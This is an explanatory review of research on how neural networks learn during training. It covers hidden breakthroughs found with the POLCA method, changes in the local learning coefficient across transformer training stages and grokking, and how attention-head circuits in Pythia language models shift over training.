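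The researchers trace it to the gradients. A token's gradient shows how each weight should change to reduce that token's loss. If one token's loss would fall when a weight increases and another's would fall when it decreases, any change to that weight lowers one loss and raises the other. *D* for the gradients was already high at the start of training and peaked around the bend. The loss surface also became flatter around the bend, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that updates overshot because they were too large for some tokens. Overshooting would be expected to go with a sharper surface.

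Larger models do better both before and after the bend. The loss at the bend is 4.05 for the smallest model and 3.16 for the largest, and most of this advantage is already there by step 32. After the bend, the larger models also improve faster, and their changes in loss on different tokens cancel less. Yet the gradients from different tokens oppose each other more in larger models when averaged over all the weights. Mircea and colleagues suggest that a larger model still has more weights on which many tokens' gradients agree. They found more such weights in the larger models but didn't test whether these weights cause the faster improvement.

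A high *D* doesn't prove that learning one thing damages another, because token losses that jitter at random would also nearly cancel out. *D* also shrinks when the checkpoints are further apart, which suggests that some of the movement is temporary. Still, the model does seem to gain something useful during the slow period. On several downstream tasks, checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight OLMo model from after its bend usually beat checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight model that had the same mean loss but came from before its bend.

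### Splitting the loss of a single example

Even a separate loss curve for each token can hide changes, because predicting one token may depend on several skills. To get the tens digit of 907 + 526, a network has to add 0 and 2 and also carry the 1 from 7 + 6. If it learns to add digits and to carry at different times, the two improvements can be hard to tell apart in that token's loss curve.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate such improvements with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It treats the network's weights as a point that training moves through a space with millions of dimensions. Earlier research had found that most of this movement is along a few directions.

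POLCA first chooses a set of directions. At regular checkpoints, it adds the direction in which the loss surface curves most strongly, excluding those already chosen. This direction is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a network with about 9.5 million weights, the researchers chose 50 directions, one for every 200 training steps.

POLCA then assigns each example's loss change to these directions. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of a direction *b* to the loss change of an example *x* is approximately

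$$s_b(x)\, d_b,$$

where *s* is the slope of that example's loss along *b* at the first checkpoint and *d* is the distance the weights then moved along *b*. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, the direction gets credit for a fall of 0.2. POLCA also adds a small correction for curvature. The running total of these contributions is the example's *projected loss* along *b*.

Next, the researchers drop any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, they drop the tokens whose own projected loss rises, then use a clustering algorithm to group the rest by the shape of their projected loss curves. Because they cluster the tokens separately for each direction, one token can belong to several groups.

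Finally, they look for a sudden change in each curve *f*. They locate it at the step *t* that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)],$$

which compares the change just after *t* with the change just before it. A group has a *hidden breakthrough* if the average of these steps, over its members, falls after a chosen step τ from which the total loss is flat. For the arithmetic network, Δ was 100 steps and τ was step 1,000.

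This definition is permissive. It sets no minimum size for a breakthrough, and since every curve has some step where the expression is largest, even a small wobble can count. It also doesn't limit how much the total loss may still change after τ. As written, the expression is largest where a curve bends upwards most sharply, which for a falling loss is the end of the drop. A group could therefore count as having a hidden breakthrough even if most of its drop came before the plateau.

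### Carrying the one

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They could check the groups because the rules of addition determine exactly which digits receive a carry. They looked for the group with the highest share of carries, excluding groups of mostly thousands digits, where a carry is easy to spot. They also counted how many groups had a hidden breakthrough.

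| What the clustering used | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Each token's ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA directions from shuffled checkpoints | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but were almost useless for finding carries. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens digit 45% of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5% of the time, so the loss curves' 51.4% is little better than chance. POLCA's best group was nearly all carries and contained about 74% of the carries that the algorithm assigned to any group along that direction.

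The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because 97.3% is the best result from groups along many directions, while clustering on the ordinary loss produced only two groups. Random directions also reached 90.2%, so finding carries doesn't depend much on choosing the right directions. The timing result depends on that choice a lot, since using random directions reduced the share of groups with a hidden breakthrough from 35.5% to 3.1%. A group's contents can be checked against the rules of addition, but the timing of its breakthrough can't be, because there is no independent record of when the network learned to carry.

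Another weakness is that the algorithm chooses the number of groups based on settings such as the minimum group size, which was 150 tokens here. The researchers picked the settings that worked best on this arithmetic task, so some of the success may come from tuning. They compared different sets of directions but reported no comparison of clustering settings. Splitting one group into two could change the 35.5% even if the network's training were identical.

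### Commas and newlines

The researchers also trained a three-layer language model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and tracked 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and dropped 4 along which the average projected loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description, meaning one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the group at some position in a four-token window. One group consisted of commas after parenthetical phrases, and another of repeated newlines. Some projected loss curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

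Unlike with the carries, the researchers had no known correct labels to compare the groups with. The software proposed descriptions based on parts of speech, and the researchers refined them by reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each group. That shows the groups have something in common, but it's a much weaker check. A label such as "comma after a parenthetical phrase" would be more convincing if most such commas in the test text had ended up in the group, but the researchers didn't report whether they did. They had also removed the tokens whose projected loss rose, which on average were more than half of the tokens for each direction.

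One group consisted of appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them), and another of similar phrases that weren't appositives, such as items in a list. When one group's projected loss along one direction fell, the other's tended to rise by a smaller amount. This looks like small-scale zero-sum learning between two constructions that are easy to confuse.

### Is a breakthrough a change of mechanism?

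It's tempting to conclude that the network acquired a new piece of machinery at each hidden breakthrough. The evidence doesn't go that far.

A loss curve can bend sharply without any sudden change inside the network. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the margin of the correct one rises steadily through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The loss falls quickly and then levels off, going from 4.02 to 2.13, 0.69, 0.13 and 0.02. The formula for locating breakthroughs puts one where the margin crosses zero, even though the margin rose at a constant rate.

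A token's projected loss along one direction can also fall without the network getting any better at predicting that token. The contributions from all directions, including the ones POLCA leaves out, have to add up to roughly the token's actual change in loss. If the token's loss is flat while its projected loss along one direction drops by 0.5, the contributions from the other directions must have risen by about 0.5 in total. The drop may reflect a real reorganisation, with one way of predicting the token replacing another, or it may come from the way POLCA divides up the loss.

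An intervention could help settle this. For example, researchers could undo the movement along the carry direction and see whether the network loses its ability to carry while still adding digits correctly. Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't try this, or a test like Naidu and colleagues' removal of the carry. The evidence so far for the POLCA groups is that certain tokens improved together along a certain direction.

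## Can a network become simpler while its loss barely moves?

POLCA follows the directions in which the loss surface curves most. Other researchers focus on directions in which the weights can move with little or no effect on the loss. A network with many such directions works about equally well with many different weight settings, and in that sense its solution is simple. If training adds more of these directions, the network becomes simpler, but the loss curve may not show it.

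The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures how complex a network's solution is. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, where the weights can change in more ways with little effect on the loss. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which different weights can compute the same function.

### How quickly the good weights run out

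Suppose a network has reached weights *w*\* with the lowest loss in their neighbourhood. Pick a small threshold ε and take all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. Together they fill a certain volume, *V*(ε). A stricter threshold leaves a smaller volume, and the LLC, written λ, is the rate at which the volume shrinks:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

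Here *c* is a constant and ε is small. (The full formula can also include a power of log(1/ε), but it plays no part in the examples below.)

With a single weight, the volume is a length. If the loss is *w*², it stays below ε as long as *w* is within √ε of zero. For a threshold of 0.0001, that is 0.01 on either side. If the loss is *w*⁴, *w* can be up to the fourth root of ε from zero, which is 0.1. If the threshold is made 10,000 times smaller, the first distance shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, while the second shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, a factor of only 10. The volumes scale as ε to the powers 1/2 and 1/4, so the LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

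The LLC measures how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the loss threshold gets stricter, so the common description of a low LLC as a wide valley in the loss surface is slightly misleading. A loss of 100*w*² makes a valley ten times narrower than *w*² does, but both valleys narrow by a factor of 100 when the threshold gets 10,000 times stricter, so both have an LLC of 1/2.

If each weight has its own term in the loss, the weights' contributions to the LLC add up. The loss *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² has an LLC of 3/2. If the third weight has no effect, the LLC falls to 1. It is also 1 for *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴, where all three weights matter but two of them matter less near the minimum. A network whose loss grows like *w*² in each of its *d* weights has an LLC of *d*/2, so twice the LLC is a rough count of the weights that matter.

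Redundant weights lower the count too. Suppose the loss is (*uv* − 1)². Any pair with *uv* = 1 has zero loss, so there is one free direction and the LLC is 1/2, not 1. Rescaling a working ReLU unit gives the same kind of free direction, but this symmetry is present throughout training, so it can't explain a falling LLC alone. The solution itself has to change. For example, if a unit stops affecting the output, the weights that feed it become free.

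### Estimating the LLC with a random walk

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that instead disturbs the weights at random and records how much the loss rises. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used it to follow two small transformers through training. The estimate is

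$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big].$$

The last term, ℓₙ(*w*\*), is the loss of the checkpoint on *n* examples. The term before it is the average loss along a random walk that starts at the checkpoint. Each step of the walk combines a move downhill, a pull back towards the checkpoint and some random noise. In the long run, the walk visits weights *w* with a probability proportional to

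$$\exp\Big\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big\}.$$

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the walk avoids high losses. It always appears multiplied by *n*, so *n*β works like an effective number of examples. The number γ sets how strongly the walk is pulled back to the checkpoint, which determines how far away it can move.

If the weights can move in many directions without raising the loss, most of the noise doesn't raise it. The average loss is then only a little above the checkpoint's, and the estimate is low.

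The single-weight examples are a good way to check the estimate. Without the pull, the average loss along the walk is 1/(2*n*β) for a loss of *w*², and multiplying by *n*β gives exactly 1/2. For *w*⁴, the average is 1/(4*n*β), so the estimate is 1/4.

In theory, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined only at a minimum of the loss. A network usually isn't at a minimum during training, so changes in the estimated LLC are more reliable than its absolute value.

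### Why a simpler solution wins a tie

The LLC matters in singular learning theory because it helps determine which weights are most probable given the data. Take a region of weights around a solution *w*\*. Its *free energy* is minus the logarithm of the region's total probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions, so the most probable region has the lowest free energy. Watanabe showed that for large *n*,

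$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

The first term is the total loss over all *n* examples. The second comes from the volume of weights whose loss is close to the minimum. The probability of any particular weights falls off as exp(−*n*ℓₙ), so weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/*n* contribute almost nothing. The remaining weights fill a volume of roughly *V*(1/*n*), which is *c* times *n* to the power −λ. The negative logarithm of this volume is λ log *n* plus a constant.

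Suppose two solutions have the same loss on a million examples, but one has an LLC of 10 and the other has an LLC of 12. The first terms are equal, so, ignoring the constants, the simpler solution is 1,000,000², or a trillion, times as probable.

Under the formula, the simpler solution can have a slightly higher loss and still have the lower free energy. At *n* = 1,000,000, log *n* is about 13.8, so a fall of 44 in the LLC lowers the free energy by about 608, or about 0.0006 per example. The simpler solution therefore has the lower free energy as long as its loss per example is higher by less than about 0.0006.

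Loss matters more relative to the LLC as the data grow, since *n* grows much faster than log *n*. In the very small network that Chen and colleagues studied, the weights can form a pentagon, with an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069, or a hexagon, with an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The formula, with a constant added for each shape, predicts that the pentagon is more probable up to about 600 examples and the hexagon after that. When the researchers sampled from the actual distribution, the switch came at about that point.

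In that example, the network becomes more complex as its loss falls. The formula also allows the LLC to fall while the loss stays roughly constant, which lowers the second term and leaves the first roughly unchanged. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on both studies, says he predicted in mid-2023 that networks would go through such stages. The formula doesn't determine whether or when training will produce one.

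### Two small transformers that became simpler

Hoogland and colleagues studied two networks. One is a language model with about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. The other has about 50,000 weights and does *in-context linear regression*. Each prompt contains a series of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of numbers and *y* is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The weighting changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to work it out from the pairs. Its loss is the squared error of its predictions of *y*.

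The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve lightly and divided training into stages wherever the curve levelled off. After setting the stages, they looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure that coincided with them.

| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | | | | |
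| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses position; learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change |
| **Regression model** | | | | |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts zero whatever the prompt |
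| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the pairs in the prompt |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many normalisation weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change |

The LLC mostly rises while the loss falls, as one would expect of a network acquiring new abilities. But the LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4.

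LM3 is the weakest of these cases. The loss fell by 0.18 in 2,000 steps, about twice as fast as in the next stage, so the curve wasn't flat. The fall in the LLC was also small compared with the rise of 49 before it. That fall doesn't seem to be an accident of one run, since the same stages appeared in five runs with different random seeds. But Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the language model got simpler just as it was building the first half of its induction circuit. They suggest that interaction between the heads may be involved.

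LM2 underwent a different kind of hidden change. The heads that would form the induction circuit began to connect before the researchers could measure any sign of the circuit in the heads' attention or the network's output. Heads later in the network had started to read from the part of its internal activity that earlier heads wrote to.

The regression model provides better evidence. LR3 and LR4 together cover 280,000 of the 500,000 training steps but account for less than 5% of the total fall in loss. Over the same period, the LLC lost about a third of what it had gained in LR1 and LR2. When the researchers repeated the estimates with different random noise, the standard deviation averaged about 4, so the LLC's falls of 12 and 44 are unlikely to be noise. All five runs of the regression model also went through these stages.

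#### What collapsed

Transformers usually contain *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the internal activity to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights in the final normalisation step went to zero, as did many weights in the output layer, so the network's prediction came to depend on only a handful of coordinates. In LR4, weights also went to zero in earlier normalisation steps, especially the one before the first attention layer.

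This could lower the LLC because if a coordinate is multiplied by zero, the next output weight has no effect and can take any value. By the counting rule above, each weight freed could reduce the LLC by up to 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall, but they didn't test this, for instance by preventing the collapse and checking whether the LLC still fell.

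The simplification also made the network worse on prompts with unusually large inputs in LR3 and LR4, while it kept improving on typical prompts. The decline appeared when the inputs had more than three times the variance of the training data, meaning they were at least about 1.7 times as large. It didn't show up in the ordinary test loss because such inputs are rare in the test data.

Curvature, the more traditional measure of a loss surface, gave different results from the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues measured the regression model's curvature with the Hessian, which POLCA also uses. The Hessian statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages. From about step 120,000, near the end of LR3, the curvature was rising while the LLC continued to fall.

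The two measures can move in opposite directions because curvature depends on how steep the surface is, while the LLC depends on how many directions affect the loss and how the loss grows along them. For example, changing the loss from *w*₁² + *w*₂² to 5*w*₁² raises the total curvature from 4 to 10 but lowers the LLC from 1 to 1/2.

#### Does the formula explain the falls?

Murfet counts LM3, LR3 and LR4 as examples of what he had predicted. The regression stages fit the description if "roughly constant" allows for a slow decline in the loss, but that decline isn't negligible in the formula. In LR4 the loss fell by 0.05, which with a million examples counts about 80 times as much as the fall of 44 in the LLC. The fall in the LLC would count for more only with fewer than about 8,000 examples. This comparison is rough, since the formula assumes a log-probability loss and not a squared error.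 So a preference for simplicity isn't needed to explain why the network moved, since it also moved to a lower loss.

A more basic problem is that the formula doesn't explain why a network would settle on a more complex solution first when a simpler one has a loss that is no higher. Apart from the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, a solution with a lower LLC and a loss that is no higher has the advantage at every number of examples. The pentagon and the hexagon are different because each has an advantage, and which one is favored changes as examples are added. The formula also describes probabilities for a given amount of data, whereas a training run is a sequence of steps through the space of weights.

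Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories don't explain the stages in which the LLC falls. In a well-understood theory of *deep linear networks*, which have no ReLU or similar function between layers, networks learn increasingly complex approximations of the data. The standard Bayesian transitions, like the one from pentagon to hexagon, also raise the LLC. The researchers point out that a lower LLC at constant loss would reduce the free energy, but they call a full theoretical account "an open problem".

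### Learning to sort with two heads

The regression model became simpler, but it is hard to describe how, except that many weights went to zero. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a network small enough that we can see what each part does before and after the LLC falls. The network has one layer with two attention heads. It receives ten different numbers from 0 to 50 in random order and has to output them in ascending order, one at a time.

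The network must next write the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. Each head does this in two parts. One part gives the most attention to numbers slightly above the current one. The other copies whatever number the head attends to by raising that number's score. For the list 8, 3, 5, a network that has just written 3 should attend more to 5 than to 8, and so write 5.

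The network goes through three stages. In roughly the first hundred steps, it learns to sort, and the loss drops steeply while the LLC rises. Both curves then level off for a while, and the two heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. In the third stage, the heads divide the numbers between them, so that each copies several unbroken blocks and the overlap disappears. Urdshals and Urdshals call this *vocabulary-splitting*. The LLC falls during the split and then settles.

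The loss also fell during vocabulary-splitting, so this isn't an example of a network getting simpler at constant loss. Accuracy may well have been flat, but that is a guess, because the researchers report 100% accuracy without separate figures for the stages. They saw no difference between the training loss and the held-out loss, so the network wasn't getting simpler by discarding memorised answers, as it does in grokking.

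#### Is simplicity the reason for the split?

Weight decay could explain why a network gets simpler, so Urdshals and Urdshals trained the same network without it. The heads still specialised, though less cleanly, and the split was clear mainly for numbers below 20. The LLC fell considerably between steps 1,985 and 10,066, and the loss fell further as well. In another run, they also removed layer normalisation and again saw a partial split and a drop in the LLC.

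Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that networks may have a natural preference for simpler solutions. Their experiments show that the split doesn't require weight decay. But they also explain how the split helps the network sort, so the experiments don't show that simplicity drives it.

Within a block, a head's attention has to decline steadily from smaller numbers to larger ones, so that the next number up always gets the most attention. If the attention score can drop by 10 across a block of 50 numbers, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by only 0.2. If the block covers 10 numbers, the scores differ by 1, and the head can separate the numbers much more reliably. Smaller blocks therefore give a lower loss, particularly on lists whose numbers are close together.

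If this explanation is right, networks trained on lists with smaller gaps should develop steeper attention and smaller blocks. Urdshals and Urdshals varied the average gap between neighbouring numbers from about 2 to about 18. Steepness times the average gap stayed roughly constant, and the blocks grew with the gap. The networks seem to divide up the numbers until they can separate neighbours well enough, after which there is little more to gain. Gradient descent on the loss could produce all of this without any preference for simplicity.

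Some reorganisations didn't show up in the LLC. In a network with three heads, the third head changed its role completely around step 5,900. The loss on unfamiliar lists dropped, but the change wasn't visible in the LLC or the ordinary loss. In a network that sorted numbers from a range about four times as large, one head went from covering part of the range to covering all of it late in training, again without a fall in the LLC.

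#### A head that works against the other

Urdshals and Urdshals also trained the two-head network on lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7. At first the heads split the numbers between them, but one head's blocks kept shrinking, and the LLC kept falling. When the blocks could shrink no further, that head began to lower the score of every number it attended to, the opposite of copying, while the other head copied the whole range. Urdshals and Urdshals call this *copy-suppression*, after a similar head in the language model GPT-2.

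Accuracy can't reveal what the suppressing head contributes. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced its output with its average, the network sorted just as accurately, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less confident. (In GPT-2, by contrast, such heads seem to reduce overconfidence.)

The arrangement a network ends up with depends on how much the gaps vary. For lists with an average gap of about 5, a variance of up to 6.8 led to one head being practically switched off, 7.6 to 10.5 led to copy-suppression, and 10.8 or more led to vocabulary-splitting. Urdshals and Urdshals think that more uniform lists are easier to sort, so the second head has less to contribute and weight decay shrinks it.

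As in the regression model, getting simpler didn't make the network better on unfamiliar inputs. When the network that was trained on ordinary lists split its numbers, its loss fell on ordinary lists but not on lists with closer numbers. For the network trained on closer numbers, the loss on ordinary lists rose as the LLC fell. The run without weight decay was an exception, as its LLC also fell but it ended with a lower loss than the standard network on both kinds of list.

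#### Hard to undo

The two arrangements also respond differently to further training. The network that had split its numbers switched to copy-suppression when Urdshals and Urdshals trained it on lists with closer numbers. The copy-suppressing network kept its arrangement when they trained it on ordinary lists, although a network trained on those lists from the start would have split the numbers.

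They offer two reasons. The first is that the copy-suppressing network has a considerably lower LLC, which means the solution has more room around it and should be harder to leave. Murfet has similarly suggested that parts of a network whose LLC has risen and then fallen should resist further change. The second is that a head's blocks can shrink gradually to nothing, after which the head can start to suppress, but there is no equally gradual way back.

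The second reason seems stronger. The LLC comparison is between networks trained on different data, and the researchers used different random-walk settings for each, including a different pull towards the checkpoint. A fall in the LLC also can't be enough to make a network resist change, because the LLC of the network that split its numbers had fallen too, and further training changed that network easily.

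### What happens to the LLC during grokking

During grokking, the training loss can be near zero both before and after the network generalises. If the memorising and generalising solutions differ in complexity, their LLCs should differ too. Singular learning theory links a lower LLC to a lower expected error on new data of the same kind, which suggests that the LLC should fall when the network generalises.

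Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found that a network can become simpler while its loss barely moves. They trained networks to add modulo 53, using one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their input instead of applying ReLU. They estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity, from the training data only and averaged the results over 100 runs.

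The networks showed the usual long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed. It therefore tracked held-out accuracy, even though it was measured without held-out data. Cullen and colleagues note that a 2023 project by Panickssery and Vaintrob found much the same.

The LLC also kept falling after training accuracy and held-out accuracy had both levelled off. The total curvature, which had fallen with the LLC during grokking, now rose. Hoogland and colleagues saw the two measures diverge in a similar way late in training, in a different kind of network on a different task. Cullen and colleagues' explanation is that weight decay continues to simplify the network, while the loss surface gets steeper in the directions that still matter.

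#### The formulas don't settle which solution is simpler

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of such networks. For a typical solution that has learned useful features, with *K* hidden units and addition modulo *p*, they get

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1).$$

Each hidden unit has 2*p* incoming weights and *p* outgoing ones. One direction is free because these units can also be rescaled, so 3*p* − 1 directions matter, and each contributes 1/2.

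For a memorising solution, they assume that the hidden layer has barely moved from its random starting point and that only the output layer has learned. The LLC then lies between *p*(2*p* − 1)/2 and *pK*/2.

With the experiment's values, *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, the formulas give about 80,900 for the generalising solution and at most about 27,100 for the memorising one. If grokking leads to a simpler solution, the generalising value should be the lower of the two. Cullen and colleagues warn that the first formula gives only a reference value. If only some of the units do distinct work, the LLC depends on the number of those units rather than on *K*. But for the generalising value to fall below even the upper limit for memorisation, fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 units would have to do distinct work. The comparison is also uneven because the memorising formula leaves out the hidden weights.

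Their experiments confirmed that the final LLC grows in proportion to both *K* and *p*. That supports the form of the first formula but doesn't test whether generalising solutions have a lower LLC than memorising ones. The evidence that they do comes from the measured curves.

#### Can the LLC predict when a network will grok?

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to relate free energy to the timing of grokking. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy. If grokking works the same way, the logarithm of the time it takes should depend linearly on the change in free energy between the memorising and the generalising network.

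Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 on 40% of the possible pairs, and 168 of them grokked. A line through those 168 runs had a consistent slope, but the points were so scattered that the change in free energy explained little of the variation in time. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because Lakkapragada defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one but then takes it to be negative, which would mean that the free energy had gone up. A second test, on 60 runs of a small network like the one Chen and colleagues studied, was inconclusive because the slope switched from upward to downward when Lakkapragada used a different method to locate the transitions.

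A weak result isn't surprising here, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference in their energies doesn't determine. Lakkapragada leaves measuring such barriers to future work. Cullen and colleagues are more cautious about timing. They use the LLC to rank solutions and treat when training moves between them as a question about the optimiser's dynamics.

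The two studies also seem to disagree about which kind of network is simpler. Lakkapragada mentions, without showing the data, that on the task of learning a wave-like function, a wide ReLU network that memorised the examples had a *lower* LLC than a network that generalised. But the second network had a completely different structure: it was a linear model built from sines and cosines. A wide ReLU network has many redundant weights, which can keep its LLC low even when it has only memorised its examples. Cullen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each network with itself at different points in training.

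## Do the circuits of a language model keep changing after it has learned a skill?

Attention heads in the small list-sorting networks took on new roles after the networks had learned to sort, and the same happens in much larger networks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of this. It traced the circuits for four simple skills in Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using checkpoints from throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. Once a model had learned a skill, its performance generally held steady, apart from minor fluctuations and one real decline in the smallest model, but the heads responsible for the skill were less stable.

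One of the four skills is completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This relies partly on *successor heads*, which raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". In the model with 160 million weights, the main successor head lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head six layers further on began to show it more strongly. Another head learned to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped copying them at about 30 billion.

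### The same steps with different heads

Tigges and colleagues focused on one skill, *indirect object identification*, to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The trained Pythia models do this in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. A second group uses this to steer a third group, the name-copying heads, away from "John". The name-copying heads then raise the score of "Mary", while other heads lower the score of "John".

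At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues found the heads that fitted each role and measured the share of the role's effect that came from them. For the last step of the algorithm, for example, they disabled those heads and divided the damage by the damage from disabling everything that could have contributed. The share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights. It did not shift dramatically when heads swapped roles, so the researchers concluded that the algorithm had stayed the same.

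That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but a share of 50% leaves half of the effect unexplained, and that half could have changed a good deal. The researchers tested only one of the four skills this way, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Circuit size followed no clear pattern. Some circuits stayed about the same size through training, while others fluctuated considerably.

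### Measuring a head's share of the work

Yao and colleagues studied one skill, subject-verb agreement, in much finer detail. They looked at attention heads and at individual *neurons*, the simple units that make up the rest of each layer. Each test sentence had a phrase between the subject and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors", and the sentences came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

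The *agreement gap*, written *G*, measures agreement by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, calculated for each sentence and averaged over 192 pairs. At the end of training, pythia-1b had a gap of 3.48, so the right verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

A component's *necessity* is the share of the gap that disappears when its activity is fixed at its average over many sentences:

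$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G}$$

Its *sufficiency* is how far the model's preference moves towards the other verb when the component receives the activity it would have had on the other sentence of the pair:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}$$

*G*\_other is the gap when the model reads the other sentence in full, with positive values still favouring the original verb. It is −3.48 for the final model.

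Head 7 of layer 13 mattered most at the end of training. Fixing its output at the average lowered the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so its necessity is 67%. Swapping its output lowered the gap to −1.25, which reversed the model's preference. The gap changed by 4.73 out of a possible 6.96, so the head's sufficiency is 68%. Both measures are matters of degree, despite their names, and Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of the two.

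They estimated how many neurons it takes to produce half of the effect. They first used gradients to estimate how strongly each neuron at the subject's position supported the right verb, and ranked the neurons by this estimate. They then intervened on the top neurons together and looked for the smallest group whose necessity and sufficiency were both at least 50%. Testing every group size would have taken too much compute, so they tested sizes that were powers of two and interpolated between them.

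### How agreement moved inside pythia-1b

The table tracks the three main heads and the number of subject neurons needed for half of the effect. L15H7 means head 7 of layer 15.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
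| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

The model's accuracy slipped from 99.0% to 94.8%, but it became more confident on average, with its agreement gap rising from 3.21 to 3.48. Its errors came from sentences where the noun next to the verb differed in number from the subject, such as "the guard near the doctors". Over the same period, L13H7 went from having almost no role in subject-verb agreement to doing most of the computation for it.

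The handover was gradual, and the subject neurons were more stable than the heads. All 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000 had already been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still among the final 31. However, the path of their signal changed. To trace it, Yao and colleagues swapped a neuron's activity and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the swap while preventing one head from passing the change on. The part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head. Early in training, the leading neurons affected the verb through L15H7. Later, neurons began to affect it through both heads, and by the end most did so through L13H7.

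The number of neurons fell steeply at first, reached its lowest point at step 18,000, about an eighth of the way through training, and then rose again. The count covers only neurons at the subject's position, so it excludes any work that moves to the verb's position, as some probably did. If the target is 70% of the effect instead of half, the count for pythia-1b rises at the last checkpoint, and Yao and colleagues suspect this is because the model increasingly uses neurons at the verb's position.

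Another check supports the idea that the circuit became more concentrated. The researchers took 1,024 high-ranking neurons together with the relevant heads and measured how much of the neurons' contribution came from the top 16. At step 2,000, the top 16 accounted for 12% of the necessity and 18% of the sufficiency. By the end of training, they accounted for 52% and 65%.

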